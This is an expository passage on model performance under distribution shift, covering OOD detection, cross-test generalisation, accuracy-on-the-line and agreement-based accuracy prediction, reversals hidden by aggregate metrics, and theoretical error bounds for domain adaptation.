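A coverage check could also warn operators about unfamiliar inputs after release, when nobody knows the right answers. Fourel, Devianne and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials*, with networks that predict how concrete deforms internally under load. They simulated four types of concrete, in which the stones embedded in the cement made up 20% or 40% of the volume and were either compact or elongated.

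They trained four specialised networks on one type of concrete each and a general network on all four types, stopping when the training error reached 1%. Networks trained on concrete with 20% stone had errors of 3.07% to 4.43% on concrete with 40% stone. Errors stayed below 1.5% when networks trained on 40% stone were tested on 20%. The general network's error was below 1% on every type, but it had trained on all of them. Its result supports training on varied data but doesn't establish how it would do on a fifth type.

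To flag unfamiliar concrete, Fourel and colleagues compared internal values of the networks using *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For reference samples *x* and new samples *y*,

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

The function *k* measures similarity and falls from 1 for identical samples towards 0 for very different ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, samples are about as similar between the sets as within them, so the terms nearly cancel. But the researchers compared one new sample at a time with 160 training samples, and a single sample never matches a whole distribution. They therefore measured a baseline on 32 familiar samples that they had kept out of the reference set, and reported

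relative MMD = (MMD of new samples − baseline) / baseline.

If the baseline is 0.10 and new samples average 0.25, for example, the relative MMD is 1.5, or 150%.

Relative MMD correlated with error at 0.98 and 0.99 for the two networks trained on 20% stone, and at 0.88 and 0.86 for those trained on 40% stone. Each correlation is based on only four test sets, so it needs to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. MMD also doesn't explain why the networks trained on 40% stone did fairly well on 20%, so an alarm based on it might reject predictions that are good enough to use.

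Such alarms have done badly in larger tests. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) evaluated 15 methods that use the embeddings of graph neural networks to detect unfamiliar materials, across 264 combinations of network, property and left-out group. The best method had an average AUC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. In 111 of the combinations, the network was no less accurate on the left-out group, which fits the finding that many such groups aren't difficult. In the other 153, the best method worked better the more the network's error had risen. An operator can't use this pattern to decide whether to trust an alarm, because measuring the rise in error requires the right answers.

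Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled embeddings to test whether the embeddings contained the missing information. For two of the five properties, the classifiers could sometimes separate familiar from unfamiliar materials almost perfectly. For the other three, they did no better than chance, even when the materials differed substantially in composition. A network may discard details that it doesn't need for its training task. If it does, a new material that differs in those details can appear covered when its embedding is checked, and the network can't use those details in its prediction either.

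The concrete networks may have been easier to monitor partly because Fourel and colleagues averaged MMD over 32 samples of each type, whereas the methods in *MOOD* had to be applied to one material at a time. An operator can also average when inputs arrive in batches from one source, but not when deciding about a single input.

### Passing one test and failing another

Even a new test set covers only some of the ways that data can differ from the training data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether success on one out-of-distribution test predicts success on another. They used eight datasets of sentence pairs, including MNLI and HANS. They removed the pairs labelled "neutral", so a model only had to decide whether one sentence implies the other and would score 50% by guessing.

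They fine-tuned four sizes of the language model OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three of OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion) on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. They then tested the models on the other seven datasets. The table gives the largest models' accuracy, averaged over three runs with 128 SNLI examples.

| Test set | Kind of sentence pair | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
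|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Image captions, as in training | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Pairs on which crude rules fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
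| PAWS | Similar words in a different order | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT scored 86.0% on MNLI but only at chance level on PAWS, so a developer who tested it only on MNLI would have missed this weakness. Across the seven out-of-distribution tests, OPT averages 63.9% and OLMo2 averages 70.2%, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail. Someone who used the average to choose a model for science questions would choose the wrong one.

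Scores on different tests can also rise together simply because a model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy repeatedly during fine-tuning. For each test *d*, they fitted a curve *f*ᵈ that predicts accuracy on that test from accuracy on the training distribution. At checkpoint *t*, the *residual* is the difference between actual and predicted accuracy:

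*e*ₜᵈ = (accuracy on test *d*) − *f*ᵈ(accuracy on the training distribution).

The *partial correlation* between two tests is the ordinary correlation between their residuals over all checkpoints:

*ρ* = corr(*e*ᵈ¹, *e*ᵈ²).

Suppose a checkpoint is 90% accurate on SNLI, and the curves predict 60% on HANS and 55% on PAWS. If it scores 64% and 52%, its residuals are +4 and −3 points. If checkpoints usually have residuals with opposite signs like this, the partial correlation is negative, and checkpoints that do better than expected on HANS tend to do worse than expected on PAWS.

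The partial correlations had no consistent pattern. The same two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations didn't strengthen with model size. Passing one test therefore didn't reliably predict passing another.

The study covers one task, fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, and models of up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. The partial correlations compare checkpoints of the same model, so they don't directly measure whether a different model that passes one test will pass another. When a model stays near 50% on a test, as OPT did on PAWS, its residuals may be mostly noise, which would weaken any correlation. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem and are enough to show that one test can't replace the others.

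### What a pass and a failure license

Passing a test supports a claim about the difference that the test covered, up to the strength tested. In the error sum, the result replaces an unknown error rate with a measured one. Suppose the earlier network, which was 99% accurate on 80% of its inputs in use, also receives contrast scans (12% of use) and other untested inputs (8%). If a representative test gives 90% accuracy on contrast scans, overall accuracy must lie between 90% and 98%, apart from sampling error. Before the test, the range was 79.2% to 99.2%.

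If a coverage check finds that the training data already covered the test, passing is still good evidence of performance on inputs of that kind, but not on unfamiliar ones.

A clear failure shows that the network doesn't work throughout the domain, but it doesn't establish that unfamiliarity was the cause, because the test cases may also be harder. Comparing the network with one trained on cases like those in the test can help settle this, as it did for CLIP.

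Developers often respond to a failure by adding the failed cases to the training data. This may well fix the problem, but similar cases are then in-distribution, so they no longer test how the network handles something new. To test the general concrete network on something new, Fourel and colleagues would need a type of concrete it hasn't trained on, such as one with 60% stone.

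## Predicting accuracy on a new domain from accuracy on the old one

Testing a network on a new type of concrete, or at a new hospital, requires correct answers for the new inputs, which are often expensive to obtain. Developers could skip some of this work if a network's accuracy on the old domain predicted its accuracy on the new one. The seven fracture networks were too few and too similar to show whether it does. Studies of hundreds of networks have found a close relationship between the two accuracies for many pairs of datasets, but also conditions under which it disappears or reverses.

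### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large networks. They measured each model's accuracy on unseen data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution. For many pairs of distributions, the models fell close to a straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. Across 219 ImageNet models, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the newer ImageNet test that Recht and colleagues had built. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4% across 162 models. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the same line.

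The fit is best on a *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes 1.28. The line is then

probit(new accuracy) = *a* × probit(old accuracy) + *b*.

If the slope *a* is 0.9 and the intercept *b* is −0.8, a model that is 90% accurate on the old domain (1.28 on the probit scale) has a predicted value of 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.8 = 0.35 on the new domain, which converts back to 64% accuracy.

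| Old accuracy | Old probit | New probit | Predicted new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | −0.04 | 48% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.35 | 64% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.68 | 75% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.29 | 90% |

The line puts the models in the same order on both domains, but their accuracy can differ between the two. Every model in the table does worse on the new domain, by 9 to 32 points. Accuracy would stay the same only if the line had a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

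Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines occur. Suppose the examples of two classes form round clouds on opposite sides of a flat boundary. A classifier's accuracy in probits is then the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If the new domain multiplies the distances by *α* and the spread by *γ*, it multiplies every classifier's probit by *α*/*γ*, so the classifiers lie on one line. The centres may also shift in a random direction. When there are many features, a random direction is nearly parallel to any given boundary, so the shift barely changes the distances. Miller and colleagues proved that the deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of features.

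The proof assumes that the push is unrelated to the features the classifiers rely on. Shortcuts violate this assumption because the domain changes in the same feature the networks use. The proof also assumes that the clouds keep their shape. The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the photographs in CIFAR-10. Ordinary noise, which is equally strong in every direction, gave a poor fit (*R*² = 0.44), but noise that varied in the same directions as the photographs gave a good one (0.93).

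They also found real datasets where accuracies on the old and new domains did not follow a single clear line. Among models that were 95% accurate at detecting tumours in tissue images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. For wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. A line therefore applies to a particular pair of domains, and sometimes only to one kind of model.

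### Estimating the line without labels

Fitting the line directly requires labelled data from the new domain. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of networks can often replace the missing labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Take several networks trained on the old domain and measure their accuracy on labelled old inputs.
2. For each pair of networks, find the share of old inputs on which both give the same answer.
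3. Find the same share on unlabelled inputs from the new domain.
4. Convert the shares to probits and fit a line that predicts new agreement from old agreement.
5. If the pairs lie close to this line, use its slope and intercept for accuracy too.
6. Put each network's old accuracy into the line to predict its new accuracy.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of the old inputs and 63.8% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 75.2%. In probits, these points are (1.28, 0.35) and (1.64, 0.68). The line through them has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.8, and finding it requires no labels for the new inputs. For a network that is 92% accurate on the old domain, the line predicts 68% accuracy on the new one.

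A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new inputs. For each pair, it sets

average probit of new accuracy = probit of new agreement + *a* × (average probit of old accuracy − probit of old agreement).

Three or more networks give enough of these equations to estimate each network's accuracy on the new domain. Baek and colleagues compared this version with several other methods, including one that uses the network's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs above it equals the network's accuracy on the old domain, then takes the share of new inputs above it as the estimate of the new accuracy. The table gives the average error of each method in percentage points.

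| New domain | *R*² of agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2, more new photographs | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

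A low *R*² was a warning sign in the two cases where the agreement method's error was largest, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that the agreement line matches the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2, the pairs lay almost exactly on a line, yet the error was 3.9 points. The agreement line had a slope of 0.839, and the accuracy line 0.768. For a network that is 95% accurate on the old photographs, the agreement line predicts about 88% accuracy on the new ones, and the accuracy line about 84%.

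Baek and colleagues leave open why the two lines usually match. The match seems specific to neural networks, since the lines differed for random forests and other classifiers. A developer with only one network can make the prediction using copies saved during its training. The average error with this method was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

Agreement can't reveal mistakes that all the networks share. Two camel classifiers that rely only on the background would agree on every photograph but get most of the zoo photographs wrong.

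### When a gain on the old domain is a loss on the new one

In the camel example, too, the network with the best test score did worse in use than the one that ignored the background.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in the tissue images. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained each one's last layer many times, varying the seed and the length of training. For nearly all ten, the versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one. The differences in accuracy on familiar hospitals were small, so they trained another 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies, and the falling trend was obvious among them, though there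 was also a rising one.

Earlier studies could easily have missed that accuracy on the new domain can fall as accuracy on the old one rises. When Teney and colleagues kept only classifiers trained for the same length of time and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band and the falling trends were no longer visible. They also found reversals, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, this time with ordinary training methods. The reversals occur when the last gains on the old domain come from features that are misleading on the new one. In that case, a developer who trains until accuracy on the old domain peaks may have trained for too long.

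The relationship can also curve. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets with a majority group and a minority group. The majority made up 90% of the old domain but only half of the new one. Suppose one model is 90% accurate on the majority and 40% on the minority, and another is 98% and 30% accurate. The accuracies on the two domains are then:

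| Model | Old domain (90:10) | New domain (50:50) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on majority, 40% on minority | 85.0% | 65% |
| 98% on majority, 30% on minority | 91.2% | 64% |

The second model is six points better on the old domain and one point worse on the new one. In the experiments, plotting majority accuracy against minority accuracy gave a crescent shape. The probit scale straightened the curve on datasets without a shortcut but not on datasets with one. To test whether shortcuts were the cause, Liang and colleagues varied the strength of a shortcut while keeping the number of training images and the size of each group fixed. The relationship curved more as the shortcut got stronger.

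Shortcuts also made the networks agree on wrong answers, so the agreement method overestimated their accuracy. In this case, a developer who can identify the groups can calculate the new accuracy directly by reweighting the groups' accuracies, without using a line.

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the trend, so that networks with higher accuracy on the old domain tend to have lower accuracy on the new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut to the label. With clean labels, accuracy on the two domains rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, the trend reversed among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Among networks that didn't fit them all, for example because training stopped early, the trend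 was still positive but weaker. Shortcuts without wrong labels did not reverse the trend in these experiments, so the reversal came from the combination of shortcuts and wrong labels.

The features that determine the right answer can't explain a wrong label, so a network has to memorise it using irrelevant features. Sanyal and colleagues analyse what happens when a new domain changes those features, using a classifier that adds up weighted features and answers according to whether the sum is positive. In a simple case, it gives a weight of 1 to each of *k* irrelevant features. The new domain lowers each of these by *γ* on average, with independent random variation of size *σ*. If an input's original sum is at most *C*, and *γk* is larger than *C*, the probability that the answer flips is at least

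1 − exp(−(*γk* − *C*)² / (2*σ*²*k*)).

With *γ* = 0.5, *σ* = 1 and *C* = 5, this is 46% for 20 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100. The individual changes are small, but they add up because they are all in the same direction. In simulations with a fixed share of wrong labels, more training data raised accuracy on the old domain and lowered it on the new one, because the classifier relied on more irrelevant features.

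### Reversals hidden by an average

Shortcuts can break the line, so a benchmark that shows a clean line may not test for them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a new domain reveals whether a model relies on shortcuts. The strong positive trend between accuracy on the old and new domains disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the trend, so they call them *misspecified*.

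Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with a set of lung images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A network that relied on tubes could do well at any hospital whose images also came from treated patients, and still miss the condition in untreated patients. A benchmark built from such hospitals would be misspecified for testing whether a network relies on tubes, but could still give a fair estimate of its accuracy on similar images.

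A new domain can also contain a reversal that its average hides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for one:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the old domain.
2. Record which labelled examples from the new domain each model gets right.
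3. Choose how many of those examples to select.
4. Adjust the selection to make the correlation between old accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible.
5. Check the result on models that played no part in the selection.

They applied it to 1,800 networks that classify chest X-rays as showing a medical finding or not. The networks had trained on four collections of X-rays, and the new domain was a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across all the new images, the correlation between accuracy on the old domain and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60. Networks that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area.

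A falling trend on three quarters of the images can coexist with a rising average because correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how large the changes are. Suppose the better of two networks is 1 point less accurate on the 77% but 10 points more accurate on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is higher by 0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 1 ≈ 1.5 points. The correlation doesn't show whether the loss on the subset is this small or large enough to matter to patients.

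Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This summary of the research is too strong, because those percentages are the sizes of subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, and even a correlation of −0.6 doesn't imply that the best model overall is the worst on the subset.

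Choosing difficult images doesn't fully explain the reversals. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, and it stayed positive on random subsets. The chest X-ray reversal persisted, though more weakly, when the networks used to select the images and the networks used to check the result had different designs. But the check used new models on the same images, so it doesn't establish that another hospital's patients would include a similar group. Models that handle both images and text, used without training on these tasks, mostly showed strong positive correlations on the selected subsets. The researchers don't take this as proof of robustness, because the models' training data may have included the public datasets, or may differ equally from both domains.

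### Are reversals typical or rare?

How well accuracy on the old domain predicts accuracy on the new one depends partly on whether it is measured over whole test sets or parts of them. Over whole test sets, the two often have a strong positive trend, as they did in six of the eight main shifts that Baek and colleagues studied. But in all seven cases they examined, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a subset of the test set where the trend reversed, so that models with higher accuracy on the old domain tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. These subsets ranged from about 6% of a set of sketches to half of a set of online comments and three quarters of the chest X-rays. They were found by searching for the lowest correlation, so the results don't show how often users would meet a reversal.

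None of these studies used a random sample of the changes that networks face in use. Teney and colleagues say that it is hard to estimate how often reversals occur, and that earlier studies may have systematically overlooked them. In the OODSelect preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues stated that the positive trend is "often" a result of combining different kinds of examples. In the published abstract, they say only that it "can be", which is easier to defend.

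Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, note that earlier studies tested methods for predicting accuracy on a new domain under inconsistent procedures, and that most covered few real-world datasets and few kinds of shift. If one method has an error of two points in one paper and another has an error of four points in a different paper, that therefore doesn't establish which method is better. Their benchmark brings together most of the commonly used datasets and the practical methods so that researchers can compare the methods under the same conditions.

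*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on evidence from the model being evaluated, whose predictions may be biased on the new domain. It proposes adding guidance from a separate, broadly trained model. The second model could expose mistakes shared by networks trained on the same data, provided it doesn't make them too.

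No method can predict accuracy under every shift from unlabelled data alone. If the right answers changed while the inputs stayed the same, the networks' outputs, confidence and agreement would stay the same, but their accuracy would change. Every such prediction therefore needs an assumption about how the domains are related. Provable error bounds also need one, though they limit the error rather than predict its value.

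### A rule for using the line

A line fitted to other models' accuracies on the old and new domains can be used to predict a new model's accuracy on the new domain only if the model was trained similarly and its accuracy on the old domain falls within their range. The prediction is for average accuracy over the whole new domain, not accuracy on any subgroup.

Anyone deciding whether to use a model on the new domain should first check the predicted accuracy against the model's accuracy on a labelled random sample of new inputs. With 400 labelled inputs, a model whose true accuracy is 70% will score between about 65.5% and 74.5% in 95% of samples. If the line predicts 75% and the model scores 62%, the sample gives the better estimate. Any subgroup that matters, such as patients with a particular condition, needs enough labelled cases of its own.

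Once the labelled sample exists, testing other models on it takes little work and gives better evidence of their accuracy than the line. The line is most useful before then, for deciding which models to test first.

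## Statistical guarantees when the distribution changes

A line fitted to the accuracies of earlier networks predicts a new network's accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Several theorems guarantee a limit on the error in a new domain, each under an assumption about how that domain relates to the old one.

### Reweighting by day and night

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on photographs taken by day and 70% accurate on photographs taken at night. If day images make up 90% of the test set, test accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If 60% of the images it classifies after deployment are night images, its accuracy there is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

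A developer who knows both mixtures can estimate the 80% from the old test by *importance weighting*. The developer weights each test image by its condition's share of images in use divided by that condition's share of the test images. A day image gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and a night image gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. The weighted share of correct answers estimates accuracy in use. If nobody has identified the conditions, the developer can train another classifier to distinguish test images from images in use. If that classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a test image a 75% chance of coming from use, the image's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

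Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 900 day images and 100 night images, this is 1,000² / 3,778, or about 265. The estimate is about as precise as one from 265 images drawn at random from use, which would have a standard error of 2.5 points. The exact standard error here is 2.8 points, almost all of it due to having only 100 night images.

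The calculation assumes covariate shift, meaning that the right answer for each image stays the same. Because it uses only two weights, it also assumes that night images in use resemble those in the test. If the test's night images show lit streets but users drive on dark country roads, the 70% may not apply.

The earlier prediction of 94.0% accuracy on the Toronto scans without contrast relied on a different assumption, *label shift*, in which the frequency of each correct answer changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that real shifts often combine the two kinds.

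Reweighting can't correct for a condition that is absent from the test. If 5% of the images in use show fog and no test image does, the weight for fog is 0.05/0, which is undefined. If a condition is rare in the test but common in use, the estimate depends heavily on a few images. For example, if fog makes up 20% of use but appears in only one test image out of 1,000, that image has a weight of 200, and whether the classifier gets it right changes the estimated accuracy by 20 percentage points.

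### A bound with an unmeasurable term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes-or-no classifiers that doesn't require the right answers to stay the same. Apart from sampling error, it is

new error ≤ old error + ½*d* + *λ*.

An ordinary test measures the old error. The *divergence* *d* measures how much the inputs of the two domains differ, relative to a class of models such as all networks of one design. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the inputs in each domain, and ½*d* is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of models. It can be estimated without labels. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single model in the class can achieve.

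The proof is short. Let *h* be the developer's model and *h*\* the model that achieves *λ*.

1. In the new domain, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. The new error of *h* is therefore at most the new error of *h*\* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. That rate is at most ½*d* higher than their rate of disagreement in the old domain.
3. In the old domain they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as the sum of their old errors.

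Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of *h*\* sum to *λ*.

The bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the class in the day and night example includes two models that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image. They disagree on 10% of the test images and 60% of the images in use, so ½*d* is 50 points. Even if *λ* is zero, the bound on the new error is 7.5% + 50% = 57.5%, while the true error is 20% and guessing would give 50%.

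Ben-David and colleagues met the same problem with real data when they trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of other products and applied them to reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, their estimate of the divergence from clothing was already well above 0.5. Products with a larger divergence still gave higher errors, so the divergence was useful for comparing sources of training data even though the bound was too large to be informative.

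Estimating *λ* requires labels from the new domain, because they are needed to measure the new error of *h*\*. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels wouldn't need to adapt an old model. For the reviews, they assumed *λ* was negligible because a classifier that gives positive weight to all positive words should work for any product. This bridging assumption is based on knowledge of language, and it would be weaker if many words were positive for one product and negative for another, as "unpredictable" is for a film's plot and a car's steering.

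### What unlabelled data can't settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid these terms in general, even by making more use of the new inputs. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small *λ*. Covariate shift together with only one of the other two does not guarantee success. A small divergence and a small *λ* are enough by the bound above, with or without covariate shift.

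In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the old domain and all have the answer 0, while the even-numbered points form the new domain and all have the answer 1. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains, so no point changes its answer. For models that split the line at a single cut-off, the divergence is tiny because the old and new points alternate so closely. But a model that has learned to answer 0 everywhere gets every new point wrong. Photographs also rarely recur exactly, so assuming that identical photographs keep the same answer rules out very little.

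The proof of impossibility uses two versions of the new domain with the same inputs but opposite correct answers. The algorithm receives labelled inputs from the old domain and unlabelled inputs from the new one, and both versions are consistent with this data. Whatever model the algorithm produces, its error rates in the two versions add up to 100%, so its error is at least 50% in one of them, however many unlabelled inputs it receives.

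Reweighting the training data can make a model worse. Suppose old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. A model must answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the old inputs is 0.7, which gives a 10% error. If all new inputs lie above 0.9 and keep their answers, this model gets all of them wrong, while a model trained on reweighted data gets all of them right. If the right answer above 0.9 has changed to 0, the results are reversed. The training data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which model is better.

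These are worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that adapting models to new domains often works.

### Learners that may refuse

An algorithm could also decline to give an answer when the new inputs look too different. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), the learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new domain. It either refuses or accepts and outputs a classifier, and with high probability it must meet two conditions:

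- **Soundness.** If it accepts, the classifier's error in the new domain is at most *ε*, a small number chosen in advance.
- **Completeness.** If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always refusing. But completeness forbids refusal only when the distribution has not changed at all, so a learner may still refuse when the change is harmless.

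This form of the soundness condition assumes that some model in the class is right on every input in both domains. Otherwise the limit becomes a constant multiple of *λ*, plus *ε*, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid a term proportional to *λ*. If the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, the completeness condition requires the learner to accept, so acceptance is no evidence that *λ* is small.

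One of their methods compares *moments*, which are averages of the input variables and of products of up to *k* of them. If the moments of the new inputs differ too much from those of the training distribution, the learner makes no predictions. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the training data and classifies by its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that are close on average in the old domain are also close in the new one. The method covers classes of functions that each lie between two polynomials that are close together, including small decision trees and *halfspaces*, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on.

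Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to networks that predict numbers. If the learner accepts, then

new error ≤ (lowest old error in the class) + *λ* + *ε*,

where errors are root-mean-square errors. They make no assumption about the new inputs. They do assume limits on the size of the network's parameters and of the answers in both domains. The training inputs must also meet conditions that keep extreme values rare. The running times below are for training inputs of limited size and leave out constants.

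| Class of networks | Running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid (S-shaped) units | Polynomial in the number of input variables and 1/*ε* |
| A single ReLU unit | Polynomial in the number of input variables, times 2^(1/*ε*) |
| Sigmoid networks of depth *t* | The same polynomial factor, times 2^((log 1/*ε*)^(*t*−1)) |
| Networks of depth *t*, with *k* units in the first hidden layer, whose outputs never change faster than their inputs | The same polynomial factor, times about 2^(*k*√*k* × 2^(*t*−1)/*ε*) |

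For a network in the last row with one hidden layer of 100 units and *ε* = 0.1, the exponent is about 20,000, so no computer could run the algorithm. The guarantee also applies only to the predictor that the algorithm builds, which is essentially a polynomial fitted to the data, so a developer can't use it to certify an existing network.

Even without a shift, the standard guarantee is loose. If the best model in the class has an error of 5%, *λ* is 10%, because it counts that error once in each domain. Adding the lowest old error gives a limit of 15%, three times the best model's error. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the lowest old error from the limit by changing the training goal. The learner looks for a predictor that disagrees with each model in the class on new inputs at most slightly more often than that model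 is wrong on old ones. This lowers the limit in the example to 10%, the value of *λ*.

Refusing a whole domain is wasteful if only its night images are unfamiliar. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any efficient learner that refuses whole domains, and works for every training distribution, into one that refuses single inputs. The new learner divides the inputs into regions and refuses any input from a region that is much more common in the new domain than in the old one. Refusing single inputs was already known to be hard for some classes as simple as halfspaces, so refusing whole domains must be hard for them too, unless the training inputs are well behaved. For halfspaces, the difficulty disappears if the learner can get the correct answers for inputs of its choice before it sees the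 new domain.

### Training a critic to disagree

The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues covers every model in a class, but a developer usually cares about one. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore keep the developer's network fixed and train a second model, the *critic*. The critic learns to agree with the network on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. Their *disagreement discrepancy* is

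Δ = (disagreement on new inputs) − (disagreement on old inputs).

If the critic always gave the right answer, Δ would be exactly the increase in the network's error. The right answers are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic achieves a Δ at least as large as the right answers would. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it follows that

new error ≤ old error + Δ + √((*n*ₒ + 4*n*ₙ) × ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*ₒ*n*ₙ)),

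where *n*ₒ and *n*ₙ are the numbers of old and new inputs, and the old error and Δ are measured on them. Suppose the critic for the day and night classifier disagrees with it on 4% of test images and 20% of images in use. Then Δ is 16 points and the bound is 7.5% + 16% = 23.5%, plus 3.4 points for sampling error if there are 10,000 images of each kind and *δ* is 1%. The true increase in error is 12.5 points, so the assumption holds. If the best critic had reached only 5 points, the bound would have been 15.9%, below the true error of 20%.

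The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to disagree with the network, while the correct labels aren't chosen for that purpose. But the critic is only a linear function of the network's internal features or of its output scores, so it might miss some of the ways the correct labels differ from the network's predictions. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the case for it depends largely on empirical evidence. They tested the bound on 11 image datasets and compared it with other methods, including a version of the confidence-threshold method from the accuracy-on-the-line studies.

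| Method | Average distance from the true error | Cases in which the true error was no higher than the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

These figures exclude networks trained to form similar internal representations of the two domains. That training removes the differences the critic uses, and for those networks the version with output scores held in only 75% of cases.

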